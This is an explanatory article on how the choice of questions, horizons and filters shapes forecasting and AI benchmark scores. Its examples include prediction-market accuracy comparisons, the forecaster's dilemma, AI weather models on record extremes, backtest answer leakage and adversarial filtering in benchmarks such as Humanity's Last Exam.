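| Yahoo! | 509 | Economics and business | 100% |
| Wikipedia | 428 | Healthcare and biology | 50% |
| Manifold, a play-money market | 372 | "Other" | 41% |

Manifold's users write their own questions, and Paleka and colleagues note that many are personal, such as whether the person asking will go to the gym today. The 3,220 conflict questions instead follow a few templates that ask whether conflict will increase in a given region over a given period, so a program can produce thousands of them by changing the place and the date. Half the benchmark comes from one database because its questions are easy to make, largely regardless of how much people want the answers.

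Suppose a model scores 0.10 on the conflict questions and 0.20 on everything else. Its average over all 6,402 questions is 0.15. Weighting the nine sources equally (the six above and three small ones) would make the average 0.19. Both averages are correct, but they describe different mixes of questions, and neither mix matches what a particular user is likely to ask.

### Near-certain questions and short horizons

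Forecasts usually improve as the outcome approaches, so an average score also depends on when the forecasts are read. Hoffman (2026), in *Kalshi banks on its predictions' accuracy*, reports that Kalshi's own researchers studied 2.3 million bets and found an average Brier score of 0.02 just before a market closed and around 0.09 three months earlier. A calibrated forecaster expects a score of 0.02 on events with a 2% or 98% chance, so most of the outcomes were probably close to settled by closing time. The two figures may also cover different contracts, since a contract open for only a week has no price from three months before it closed.

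Hoffman, citing the Forecasting Research Institute, describes Kalshi as about as accurate as superforecasters and more accurate than leading AI models. But those forecasters weren't predicting the same 2.3 million bets, so the comparison reflects the choice of questions and dates as well as skill. The mix of topics may even put Kalshi at a disadvantage, because its researchers found the best accuracy on elections and economic indicators and weaker accuracy on sports, where most of the money goes.

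Near-certain questions improve an average in the same way as short horizons. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) scored Kalshi's daily prices over the last month of the 2024 US presidential campaign. Kalshi averaged 0.041 across all 56 state and district contests but 0.182 in the seven battleground states, so the other 49 must have averaged about 0.02 or less.

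Adding easy questions also makes forecasters look more similar in accuracy. Kalshi beat FiveThirtyEight's polling model by 0.048 in the battleground states, but by only 0.012 across all 56 contests.

Analysts can also make a question set harder. When FutureSearch picked prediction markets for its own AI forecaster, it kept those with high trading volume and prices between 3% and 97%, and dropped any due to resolve within 10 days. These rules are reasonable for finding profitable bets, but they also remove the easiest questions, so a forecaster exactly as good as the market would score worse on this selection than the market does on its full list.

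### Which market was most accurate in 2024?

The best-known accuracy rates for prediction markets come from *Prediction Markets?*, in which Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University analysed more than 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign. On the eve of election night, 93% of the markets on PredictIt, a small exchange that limits each trader to $850 per contract, pointed to the right outcome. The figure was 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket.

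Other writers soon treated these figures as a ranking. DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* reported that Polymarket was the least accurate, followed by Kalshi. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) concluded that PredictIt "produced the most accurate forecasts" and called this consistent with the idea that limits on individual bets protect accuracy. It also cautioned that the platforms differ in many other ways.

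One difference between prediction markets is which questions they list. According to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025), Kalshi and especially Polymarket list more niche contracts, such as a candidate's exact winning margin or whether a candidate will say a particular word in a speech. Clinton and Huang found that these contracts were the least accurate. After they adjusted for contract type, Kalshi and Polymarket no longer differed significantly in accuracy, but PredictIt was still more accurate than both.

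A difference in the mix of contracts could produce gaps this large by itself. Two exchanges could each get 90% of ordinary election contracts and 60% of niche contracts right. If niche contracts make up a tenth of one exchange's list and three-quarters of the other's, their overall accuracy would be 87% and 67.5%.

Even after adjusting for type, some contracts are easier to forecast than others. "Who will win California?" and "Who will win Wisconsin?" are the same type of question, but in 2024 only the second was in doubt. PredictIt's remaining lead could therefore reflect better forecasts or easier contracts within each type.

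When Crane and Strumpf compared the exchanges on the same contracts and days, the ranking reversed. In the national race, the Brier scores (lower is better) were 0.219 for PredictIt, 0.185 for Kalshi and 0.166 for Polymarket. PredictIt also scored slightly worse than Kalshi on the two battleground states PredictIt listed (0.193 against 0.182) and nearly the same on two Senate races (0.119 against 0.117).

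This is weak evidence that PredictIt forecasts worse, because all 30 daily scores for the national race depend on a single outcome. Over that month Polymarket gave Donald Trump an average chance of 59.5%, Kalshi about 57% and PredictIt 53%, so the exchange that gave him the highest chance scored best. If Kamala Harris had won, the same prices would have scored roughly 0.35, 0.33 and 0.28, and PredictIt would have come first. The two studies also measured accuracy differently. Clinton and Huang counted correct calls on one evening, while Crane and Strumpf averaged squared errors over a month.

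Crane and Strumpf's results show how misleading it is to compare averages over different lists of contracts. The table below compares each of three rivals with Kalshi twice, first using Kalshi's average over every contract it listed in that group, and then using its average over only the contracts that the rival also covered.

| Rival and contests | Rival's score | Kalshi, all its contracts | Kalshi, shared contracts |
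|---|---|---|---|
| Betfair betting exchange, presidential race by state | 0.105 | 0.041 | 0.101 |
| UK bookmakers, Senate | 0.156 | 0.090 | 0.143 |
| Polymarket, House districts | 0.229 | 0.241 | 0.223 |

Betfair and Kalshi were nearly equal in accuracy on the contests that both listed. Betfair seems far worse overall because it listed only 25 of the 56 state and district contests, and most of those were competitive. Kalshi was slightly more accurate than Polymarket on the 16 House districts that both listed, although Polymarket appears better across the House districts overall.

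Bettors' interest may also affect how accurate forecasts are. Kalshi beat the polling models in the presidential and Senate races but lost to FiveThirtyEight on 24 House districts, by 0.241 to 0.192. Those districts attracted $236,000 in bets, compared with $47.5 million on the state presidential contests. If markets forecast well only where many people bet, a record built on popular contests will overstate their accuracy elsewhere.

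The evidence that markets with more trading are more accurate is mixed. Asterisk found that they were if they lasted at least 90 days, but found no significant relationship for shorter markets. The House contracts had been open for only six days. Clinton and Huang found no advantage for heavily traded markets after allowing for the type of contract.

### A program that writes the questions

Using a language model to write the questions, rather than relying on the tastes of bettors, still requires somebody to tell the model what makes a good question. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, describe a system built at FutureSearch that generated 14,073 questions and kept 1,499, or about 11%.

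The system started from 2,500 pieces of text. Of these, 2,000 were news articles and 500 were explanations of revenue forecasts, one for each company in the S&P 500 share index. An AI agent with web access read each text and proposed several rough questions about the last months of 2025. Another agent rewrote each one with definitions, dates and a source that would settle the answer. Further agents then checked the results:

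- The quality check removed questions that seemed trivial, or on which more research and better judgement wouldn't improve the forecast. Only those rated "great", the top of four grades, survived.
- The ambiguity check removed questions whose wording left room for dispute. It too required a "great".
- The resolvability check removed questions unless the agent was more than 95% confident that an AI agent could later find the answer online.
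- A trial forecast was supposed to remove questions with a probability below 2% or above 98%. There were so few that Bosse and colleagues kept them.
- A final comparison removed duplicates.

Bosse and colleagues give only the total removed, so it isn't clear which check had the most effect. Expert forecasters reviewed 149 questions and accepted about three-quarters of them. They called 17% trivial or uninteresting and 8% ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

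Much of the selection happened before any of these checks. In the rewriting stage, the agent had instructions to produce questions with a probability between 5% and 95%, ideally between 30% and 70%, and to move numerical thresholds to wherever the outcome was most uncertain. It was also discouraged from writing questions about earthquakes or share prices, because a forecaster can do little better than look up a base rate or a market price.

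These instructions suit a test meant to separate good forecasters from bad ones, and the models' Brier scores ranged from 0.134 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the best, to 0.179 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the worst. But the instructions also make the scores hard to compare with scores on other sets of questions. Gemini 3 Pro's score looks worse than the 0.09 that Kalshi reports for prices three months before closing, yet FutureSearch's system selected uncertain questions, while Kalshi's list includes whatever people bet on.

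The news articles also influenced which topics the questions covered. Diplomacy over the war in Gaza accounts for 121 of the 1,499 questions, and Iran's nuclear programme for another 61. Bosse and colleagues also noticed many questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within about three months, and the answer was almost always no. A model that has learned how slowly governments work would do well on these questions, but this might not help it forecast hurricanes or court rulings.

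Testing models on a random sample of the questions that failed only the quality check would show whether the kept questions were harder, which could reveal at least part of the filtering's effect on scores. Questions rejected as ambiguous can't be used this way, because forecasts can't be scored without an agreed outcome.

### Picking the test that suits the result

Companies and researchers can introduce a further selection effect after the forecasts are in by choosing which comparison to publish. Polymarket's chief executive has called the site "the most accurate thing we have as mankind right now". Karvetski tested this claim in *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* for Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions. On 25 central bank meetings that both had forecast, the superforecasters' average score was 0.102 and Polymarket's was 0.126.

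The comparison is fair in one important respect, because it scores both sides on every meeting and day for which both had forecasts. But Good Judgment chose the subject, and as Karvetski says, superforecasters already had a documented record of success with central banks. The result is good evidence about interest rate decisions and a fair reply to a claim that one side is always better, but it doesn't show which would forecast elections or wars better.

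Even with the questions fixed, the scores depend on how the analyst weights them. Karvetski also averaged over all 1,756 daily forecasts instead of giving each meeting equal weight, so meetings with longer forecasting periods counted for more. The superforecasters' score rose from 0.102 to 0.135 and Polymarket's rose to 0.159, which left the order the same.

When the set of questions is small, a single question can matter a lot. Katz, a researcher who studied Kalshi's economic forecasts, attributed much of Kalshi's advantage over other forecasters to one meeting of the US Federal Reserve, in September 2024 (Fortune, 2026). An analysis whose data began a month later might have found a much smaller advantage.

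Papers on time series forecasting, which predicts the next values of a sequence such as monthly sales or hourly traffic, typically test a new method on three to six data sets, although many more are available. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice of data sets can improve a method's ranking. They ran 13 methods on 13 widely used data sets and, for each method, looked for the selection that made it rank highest.

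| Data sets reported | Methods that could rank first | Methods that could rank in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |
| 6 | not stated | 77% |

Choosing which four data sets to report could make any of six of the 13 methods look best. There are hundreds of ways to choose four data sets from 13, and a method needs to rank first on only one of those combinations. A neural network called Informer ranked anywhere from first to last on individual data sets, but a careful choice of five could still rank it first overall. ETS, a much older statistical method, had steadier ranks and tied for the best median rank.

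Roque and colleagues show what selective reporting could achieve but don't estimate how often researchers do it. Their definition of cherry-picking also includes choosing a few data sets at random. An honest researcher who picks four at random may still rank the wrong method first, but won't systematically favour their own method, as they would by trying all 13 and reporting the four where it did best.

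Readers usually can't tell these cases apart. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) describes a deliberately bad method for classifying sequences, which discards the first quarter of each sequence and then applies a standard technique. The method beat the standard technique on all twenty chosen data sets, and a paper could have reported only those results without including a false number, but results on the full archive showed that the method was a bad idea.

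Large shared benchmarks are the natural response, because they stop authors from choosing their own tests. *fev-bench* (2025), a newer benchmark for time series forecasting, cites Roque and colleagues' study. The designers of a shared benchmark still decide which kinds of data to include and how much weight to give each.

### Solved problems without the failures

A list of open mathematical problems that an AI system has solved is an extreme case of this selection, because it includes only successes. The list is strong evidence that the system can solve problems of that kind, but it can't be used to calculate a success rate, because a list of ten solved problems could come from 12 attempted problems or from 1,000.

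In an experiment by Khaitan and colleagues, a model chose conjectures it considered promising and tried to settle them. It settled nine and failed on the rest, about 90% of those it chose. An announcement of only the nine successes would have been accurate and impressive, but without the failures, readers might well have guessed that the model could settle most of the conjectures it considered promising.

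Failures can go unseen even when nobody tries to hide them. Suppose ten teams each try 100 open problems, with a 1% chance of solving each one. On average, they will produce ten solutions in total. If each team announces only its solutions, the public will hear about those successes but not that the systems failed on 99% of their attempts.

The number of attempts per problem also affects the measured success rate. If a system has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. A report that counts problems solved at least once would give a success rate of 64%, while a mathematician who runs the system once should expect 5%. Real attempts are rarely independent, because a system that misunderstands a problem may fail the same way each time. Extra attempts therefore usually help less than in this example.

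A correct proof by an AI system is just as valuable to mathematics if it came after a thousand failures. But someone deciding whether to spend a month's computing budget on their own conjecture needs to know how many problems the system tried, how those problems were chosen and how many attempts each one got.

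## What happens when questions are picked after the outcome is known?

People often check forecasts only after something dramatic has happened. Suppose an event occurs on 10 of 100 days. A cautious forecaster gives it a 10% chance every day, and an alarmist gives it a 90% chance every day. On the 10 event days, the cautious forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.81 and the alarmist's is 0.01. Over all 100 days, the cautious forecaster scores 0.09 and the alarmist scores 0.73. The cautious forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but anyone who looked only at the event days would prefer the alarmist.

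### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gave the problem its name. A forecaster who expects to be judged only on disasters has to choose between reporting what they believe and protecting their reputation. Nobody puts seismologists on trial for giving no warning in years when no earthquake comes, but after an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, prosecutors tried a group of them for failing to warn the public. A court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in 2012, and Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists three years later.

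Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part and reports it. The uninformed forecaster always reports the long-run average of zero. The "extremist" also knows the predictable part but always adds 2.5 to it, or 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, largest 5% of outcomes |
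|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Uninformed | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist does best on the largest outcomes, despite being by far the worst forecaster overall. An outcome is usually in the top 5% partly because its unpredictable part was large. Those outcomes average about 2.06, and the predictable part is typically a third of that, or 0.69. The perfect forecast therefore falls short by about 1.4, while the extremist's forecast overshoots by about 1.1.

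The dilemma is worst when outcomes are hardest to predict. When the predictable part accounts for most of the variation, the reversal disappears and the perfect forecaster wins even on the extreme cases.

### Group by the forecast, not by the outcome

Selecting cases by outcome also distorts checks for bias. Tichy (2023) explains why in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, using supermarket sales as an example. Suppose half the items in a shop sell 5 units a day on average and the other half sell 15, with random variation from day to day. A perfect forecaster predicts each item's average. Nearly all the items that sold exactly 20 units today had a forecast of 15, so checking only those items makes the forecaster seem to predict too low. Nearly all the items that sold nothing had a forecast of 5, so checking only those makes the same forecaster seem to predict too high.

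If the analyst instead takes all the items with a forecast of 15, their sales average 15. This comparison is sound because a forecast is a claim about all the cases that receive it. Choosing cases by their outcomes uses information the forecaster didn't have. As Tichy points out, every item that sold nothing must have been over-forecast, because any sensible sales forecast is above zero.

### Scoring rare events without rewarding alarm

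People who prepare for floods or financial crises still have good reason to care most about extremes, but counting errors on extreme days more heavily makes a proper scoring rule improper. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 10% chance, and the scorer counts event days nine times as much as other days. The forecaster then gets the best expected score by saying 50%. If only event days count, the best forecast is always 100%.

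Weighted scoring rules solve this by weighting parts of the forecast instead of the days. The forecast must give a probability for every possible range, such as the chance that tomorrow's top wind speed will be below 50 km/h, below 51 km/h and so on. Each of these is a yes/no forecast with its own Brier score. Adding up the Brier scores across all speeds gives the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. The threshold-weighted version adds up only the scores for speeds that matter to the user, such as those above 100 km/h.

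Calm days still count under this rule. A forecaster who gave a 30% chance of winds above 100 km/h gets a penalty of 0.09 at that threshold if the day turns out calm. Because the weights don't depend on what happened, forecasters still get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, a threshold-weighted score for the top 5% of the range gave the perfect forecaster 0.018, the uninformed forecaster 0.019 and the extremist 0.575. This restored the correct order, though the perfect and uninformed forecasters' scores barely differed.

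Weighting doesn't necessarily make it easier to tell which forecaster is better. In further simulations, statistical tests based on weighted scores generally did no better than tests based on unweighted scores, and for very extreme thresholds they did much worse than a test using the unweighted logarithmic score. A single yes/no event has only one threshold, so the remedy is to score every day.

### AI models and record-breaking weather

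The forecaster's dilemma is central to a current disagreement about AI weather models. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts for cases from 2018 and 2020 in which heat, cold or wind broke the local record for that month. There were about 249,000 such cases in 2020 alone. HRES, the European weather centre's physics-based model, had smaller errors on these cases than three leading AI models at nearly all forecast horizons, although most of the AI models were more accurate than HRES over all weather.

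*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the lead researcher of the earlier study, found the same result for 2022 when it scored only the records that occurred. With a threshold-weighted squared error, which also counts false alarms, HRES did worse than all three AI models at longer horizons. The paper's figures for heat records, converted here to counts, show why.

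| Model | Records forecast per 100 that occurred | Correct | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 152 | 53 | 99 | 47 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 60 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Aurora (AI) | 38 | 27 | 11 | 73 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 37 | 18 | 18 | 82 |

HRES correctly forecast the most records, but about two-thirds of its record forecasts were false alarms. A test limited to observed records leaves out all 99 false alarms. The AI models rarely forecast records because their developers trained them to minimise average error, which pulls a forecast towards the middle of the possible outcomes. HRES instead computes one possible course of the weather, which can include extremes.

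Neither scoring method shows which model is better. The weighted squared error penalises a false alarm three times as much as a miss of the same size, which favours cautious models. By the counts in the table, HRES would be more useful than Aurora to someone who considers a missed heat record more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. Biegert and colleagues found that all the models contained roughly the same information about extremes and most of the difference between them came from miscalibration.

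Anticipating this objection, Zhang and colleagues also scored the cases in which a model forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES still scored better. This removes the reward for exaggeration, but it scores each model only on the cases where that model forecast a record, so the models are no longer compared on the same questions.

Comparing probabilities on all cases avoids both problems. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) did this for heat in 2022 in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, using systems that produce many parallel forecasts. For record heat three days ahead, two AI systems had Brier scores 24% and 21% better than the European centre's physics-based system. A statistically corrected version of the physics-based system was 14% better than the original.

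The corrected system would have looked much better in a test limited to observed records. Only 9–16% of those records were hotter than all of its parallel forecasts, about the same as for the best AI system (9–17%). This was partly because it forecast too many records. For every 100 it forecast, about 72 occurred.

### The people who called the crash

Commentators often judge experts by asking who foresaw the last crisis. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), argue that correctly predicting an extreme event may be a sign of poor judgement. Their formal model implies this, and results from two laboratory experiments and economists' forecasts in the *Wall Street Journal* are consistent with it. According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, forecasters who overreact to signals make more extreme predictions, so they are more likely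 to be among the few who get an extreme event right.

Suppose a market crashes in 5% of years, and 100 careful forecasters and 100 reckless ones try to predict the crashes. Careful forecasters predict 20% of crashes and raise a false alarm in 1% of other years. Reckless forecasters predict a crash in half of all years, regardless of the evidence. After a crash, 20 careful and 50 reckless forecasters can say they predicted it, so 71% of those who were right are reckless. Checking every crash prediction, including the false alarms, shows which forecasters to trust. A crash follows 51% of the careful forecasters' crash predictions, compared with 5% of the reckless forecasters'.

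If only 20 of the 200 forecasters were reckless, 36 of the 46 who called the crash would be careful ones. A correct call would still raise the chance that a forecaster is reckless from 10% to 22%.

The *Wall Street Journal* data covered quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation. The forecasters closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate overall, according to *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013). Those whose contrarian predictions came true once or twice gained reputations as sages, although they were wrong more often than not. A contrarian can still be a good forecaster, but this is a good reason to ask for the rest of their predictions.

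### Questions that can resolve early only one way

Questions can also be selected by outcome without anybody choosing them, because some outcomes are known sooner than others. For example, "Will X happen by 2036?" can resolve "yes" next month, but it can't resolve "no" until 2036.

Suppose a site opens 100 such questions at the start of 2026, and half of the events will happen, spread evenly over the decade. By the end of 2027, ten questions have resolved, all "yes". A forecaster who said 90% every time has a score of 0.01, while one who correctly said 50% has 0.25. Once all 100 questions have resolved, their scores will be 0.41 and 0.25. Until then, the site's users will see a better score for the worse forecaster.

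The wording of a question determines the direction of the bias. A question about whether a treaty will stay in force until 2036 can resolve early only as "no". An analyst can remove the bias by waiting until every question's deadline has passed before scoring any of them. If forecasters gave a probability for each year, the analyst can also score them sooner, for example on whether each event happened by the end of 2027, because that will be known for every question once the year ends.

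Questions with short deadlines also resolve first, and they can hide the problem. Suppose a data set contains 900 short-term questions, of which 10% resolved "yes", and 20 long-term questions that all resolved "yes" early. Overall, 12% resolved "yes", which looks unremarkable. Only splitting the questions by deadline would show that the long-term ones are a badly skewed sample.

Analysts who don't want to wait years have to work with the questions that have already resolved. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) assessed forecasts using the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by then. Their original horizons ranged from six months to more than six years.

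### An existential risk tournament, three years on

When a forecasting tournament is scored early, most of its questions may still be unresolved. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity, with some questions extending to 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions (22%) had known outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

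One of these questions was when an AI system would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%. A "when will" question like this resolves only once the event happens. If no system had reached gold, the question would have stayed open, and people who expected slow progress would have received no credit.

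The finding that forecasters underestimated AI doesn't depend on the olympiad question, however. The other three questions were about how high AI systems would score on particular benchmarks, and scores can turn out higher or lower than forecasters expect. Across all four questions, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%. Without the olympiad question, the averages would still be low, at 12.2% and 30.0%. Four questions about one fast-moving technology are weak evidence about forecasting in general, since whatever sped up progress on one probably affected the others.

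Short horizons seem to have affected the other results more. Individual forecasters couldn't beat a simple rule that predicts no change. The Institute attributes this partly to questions about unlikely events that didn't happen and quantities that change slowly. Such a rule may do badly over eighty years even if it does well over two or three.

Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate on the resolved questions, but their accuracy could differ on questions that resolve later. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Before the deadline, the question can resolve only as "yes", which would favour the experts.

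Short-term accuracy was also nearly uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risk, so the resolved questions provide little evidence about whose estimates for 2100 are more trustworthy. The next large group of questions won't resolve until 2030.

### Backtests and the time traveller

Researchers who test AI forecasters rarely want to wait for events to resolve. They often use a backtest, in which they ask a model about events whose outcomes they already know but the model, ideally, does not. Paleka and colleagues compare this to meeting a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller already knows the answer, it must be "yes", because a "no" couldn't be confirmed until 2040.

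A real question can reveal its answer in the same way. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if a model knows that the test took place in 2025 and used only questions with known answers, it can deduce that the answer is "no" without knowing anything about her health.

Paleka and colleagues looked for such questions in existing data sets. In one data set, of questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, at least 3.8% had resolved early and required no forecasting. One of these questions asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In another data set, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for anyone who knew that they had resolved by August 2024.

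Even these shares could matter when models' scores are close. If a model would otherwise score 0.20 on every question but deduces the answers to 10% of them, its average improves to 0.18. If it deduces 3.8%, the average improves to 0.192. The scores of the four Claude models in the Polymarket study described earlier were only 0.009 apart. Paleka and colleagues show that the tests can't rule out models exploiting these clues, but they don't show that any model did.

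### Questions made from yesterday's news

Some researchers generate backtest questions by giving a language model news articles and having it write questions that somebody could have asked beforehand. This produces plenty of questions, but newspapers mostly report things that happened. A newspaper will report that schools in Nevada have closed this week, but not that schools in Washington have stayed open.

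The questions can also be absurdly specific. One in a data set by Dai and colleagues asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. A body did turn up, so a sensible forecaster, who would have put the chance close to zero, would have received almost the worst possible Brier score. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in the data set are ones nobody would have asked in advance, though they acknowledge that this is a subjective judgement.

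When questions are picked after the outcome is known, a model can do well by recognising patterns in how the author wrote them. Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on the earlier questions in one such data set and tested it on the later ones, without giving it any news. It exceeded 80% accuracy on yes/no questions, where guessing gets 50%, and reached 80% on questions with four options, where guessing gets 25%. It scored only 55% on questions from Metaculus and 59% on questions from Manifold. DeBERTa had probably learned what questions with a "yes" answer look like, and was almost certainly not forecasting the events themselves.

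Generating questions from news articles also causes survivorship bias, in which cases are missing from the data because they failed. If a company closes in early 2025, journalists stop writing about it, so a program that generates questions from the news won't produce one about the company's revenue that autumn. That question would have been reasonable in 2024, and the correct answer would have been zero. A backtest without such questions overstates the accuracy of forecasters who ignore the risk of bankruptcy.

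Researchers have balanced the "yes" and "no" answers by adding slightly altered questions with the opposite answer, but Paleka and colleagues found that many of the questions remained too specific. Writing questions from an article about a plan, before anyone knows the result, avoids the bias towards things that happened. In FutureSearch's question set, for example, most of the announced plans didn't happen on time.

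### Could the tester have checked every answer?

Paleka and colleagues propose that a backtest include a question only if the tester could have verified every possible answer by the time of the test. Under this rule, a 2025 test would exclude a question about whether a civil war will start before 2036, even if the war has already begun, because a "no" could not have been verified until 2036. The test could include a question about whether a civil war started before the end of 2024.

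Part of the backtest in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) meets the rule by design. It uses 200 questions about data series such as share prices, with answers due after 7, 30 and 90 days, which gave 591 outcomes. On each date, the tester can confirm either that the figure has risen or that it hasn't.

Requiring only that a question has resolved can still bias the sample toward "yes" answers. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), which tests how news coverage affects AI forecasts, kept prediction-platform questions that had a final resolution. That filter would admit a question with a 2030 deadline if the event happened in 2025, but reject the same question if the event hadn't happened yet. Only 15% of the answers were "yes", but this doesn't show that the sample is free of the bias, for the reason given above.

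ForecastBench reduces the problem by asking about future events and scoring unresolved market questions against the crowd's forecast, so that these questions still count toward the average. But Paleka and colleagues note that a system that copies the crowd's forecast would then appear to match the best available standard.

The deadline rule also doesn't fix questions made from news. Anyone could have checked by mid-November whether a body had been found on that Detroit block, but the question exists only because one was. A sound backtest therefore also needs questions chosen without regard to their outcomes.

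Resolution dates can distort even tests of whether a model has memorized outcomes from its training data. Researchers often test for this by comparing the model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training ended. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) made a similar comparison for five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after training ended. None of the models could have memorized the answers, but four of them still did better on the questions that resolved earlier, by up to 0.061 in Brier score relative to the crowd.

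Zhang and Stadie attribute the gaps to recency, since models legitimately know more about the period just after their training than about later months. They prove that scores and outcomes alone can't separate this advantage from memory, however many questions the backtest contains. Researchers can separate the two with an outside reference, such as a model with an earlier training cutoff that responds to the passage of time in the same way.

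A tester who follows the deadline rule and also wants to exclude answers that could have been in the model's training data can use only questions with deadlines between the end of training and the day of the test. Paleka and colleagues found that this window was shrinking because developers were releasing models sooner after training them. If the window lasts six months, the backtest can't test any forecast made more than six months ahead.

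## What happens when a benchmark keeps only the questions that models fail?

Benchmark builders who use adversarial filtering deliberately drop the questions that a group of existing models, the filter panel, answers correctly. This makes the test harder, but every score then depends partly on which models were on the panel.

### Why test builders filter

A test can't rank models that all get nearly everything right. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, was the standard test of general knowledge when GPT-4 scored 86.4% on it in March 2023. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that most leading models were still scoring 86–87% more than a year later. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) compares 15 models subject by subject and discards 27 subjects, including virology, because at least 14 of the 15 models were statistically tied for a place in the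 top three.

Coding tests have the same problem. The leading models solve about 99% of the 642 programming tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), and the best system fails only four. The paper therefore also reports scores on a "Hard" set of 51 tasks, picked using model failures and a round of expert audits. Scores on this set range from 52.9% to 98.0%.

A hard subset makes gaps between systems look bigger without necessarily adding evidence. OpenAI's Astra solved 46 of the Hard tasks and Google's Gemini solved 30, but they solved the same number of the other 591 tasks. That 16-task difference is 2.5 percentage points on the full test and 31 points on the Hard set. The Hard set still couldn't distinguish the top four systems from one another.

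Removing questions helps more when benchmark builders replace them with new, harder ones. Suppose two models get different results on 2% of ordinary questions and 20% of hard ones. A test of 500 ordinary questions would contain about 10 that help rank the models, compared with about 100 in a test of 500 hard questions.

### Three filters in use

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 academic questions written by nearly 1,000 experts and published by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report in *Humanity's Last Exam* that before a contributor could submit a question, the organisers' system tried it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The system also tried questions without images on o1-mini and o1-preview. A question with an exact short answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still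 pass if one model got it right, because that model might have guessed.

Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed the filter. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, expert review reduced these to 6,000 candidates, and the organisers drew the public set and a private one from them. The filter also affected how contributors wrote questions. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, and if a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, they encouraged the contributor to change the question, for example by adding answer choices.

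Wang and colleagues built MMLU-Pro as a harder successor to MMLU. They tested eight small models, four of which were versions of Meta's Llama 2, on MMLU and dropped the 5,886 questions that more than four of the models answered correctly. They then added questions from other sources, raised the number of answer options from four to as many as ten, and had experts remove faulty questions. The finished test has 12,032 questions.

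BigCodeBench-Hard contains 148 of the 1,140 programming tasks in its parent benchmark, BigCodeBench. One of its criteria is that fewer than half the models on a panel solved the task, according to Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*

The number of models used to filter questions varies widely. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a test for AI research assistants, uses only two and drops the multiple-choice questions that both answer correctly. *ProactiveBench* (2026), which tests whether models ask for help when an image doesn't show enough, uses 22 models from 10 families to make the result depend less on any one model.

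Filtering can also make a test too hard to compare models efficiently. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025) reports that six models all solved 14 of the tasks in BigCodeBench-Hard and all failed another 76. Only the other 58 tasks could affect how the six ranked, because a task doesn't help compare models if they all solve it or all fail it.

Low scores on a filtered test aren't evidence that models know little. GPT-4o scored 2.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, and Phan and colleagues say such low scores are partly by design. Fewer than a fifth of the contributors' attempts produced a question that passed the filter, so the 2.7% doesn't measure GPT-4o's accuracy on all the questions that experts tried.

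### Two equally good models

Suppose models X and Y are equally good at a set of 100 candidate questions. Each always gets 40 right, always gets another 40 wrong, and has an even chance of getting each of the remaining 20 right. The two models' strengths are unrelated, so X's result on a question doesn't help predict Y's. Each model's expected score is 50%.

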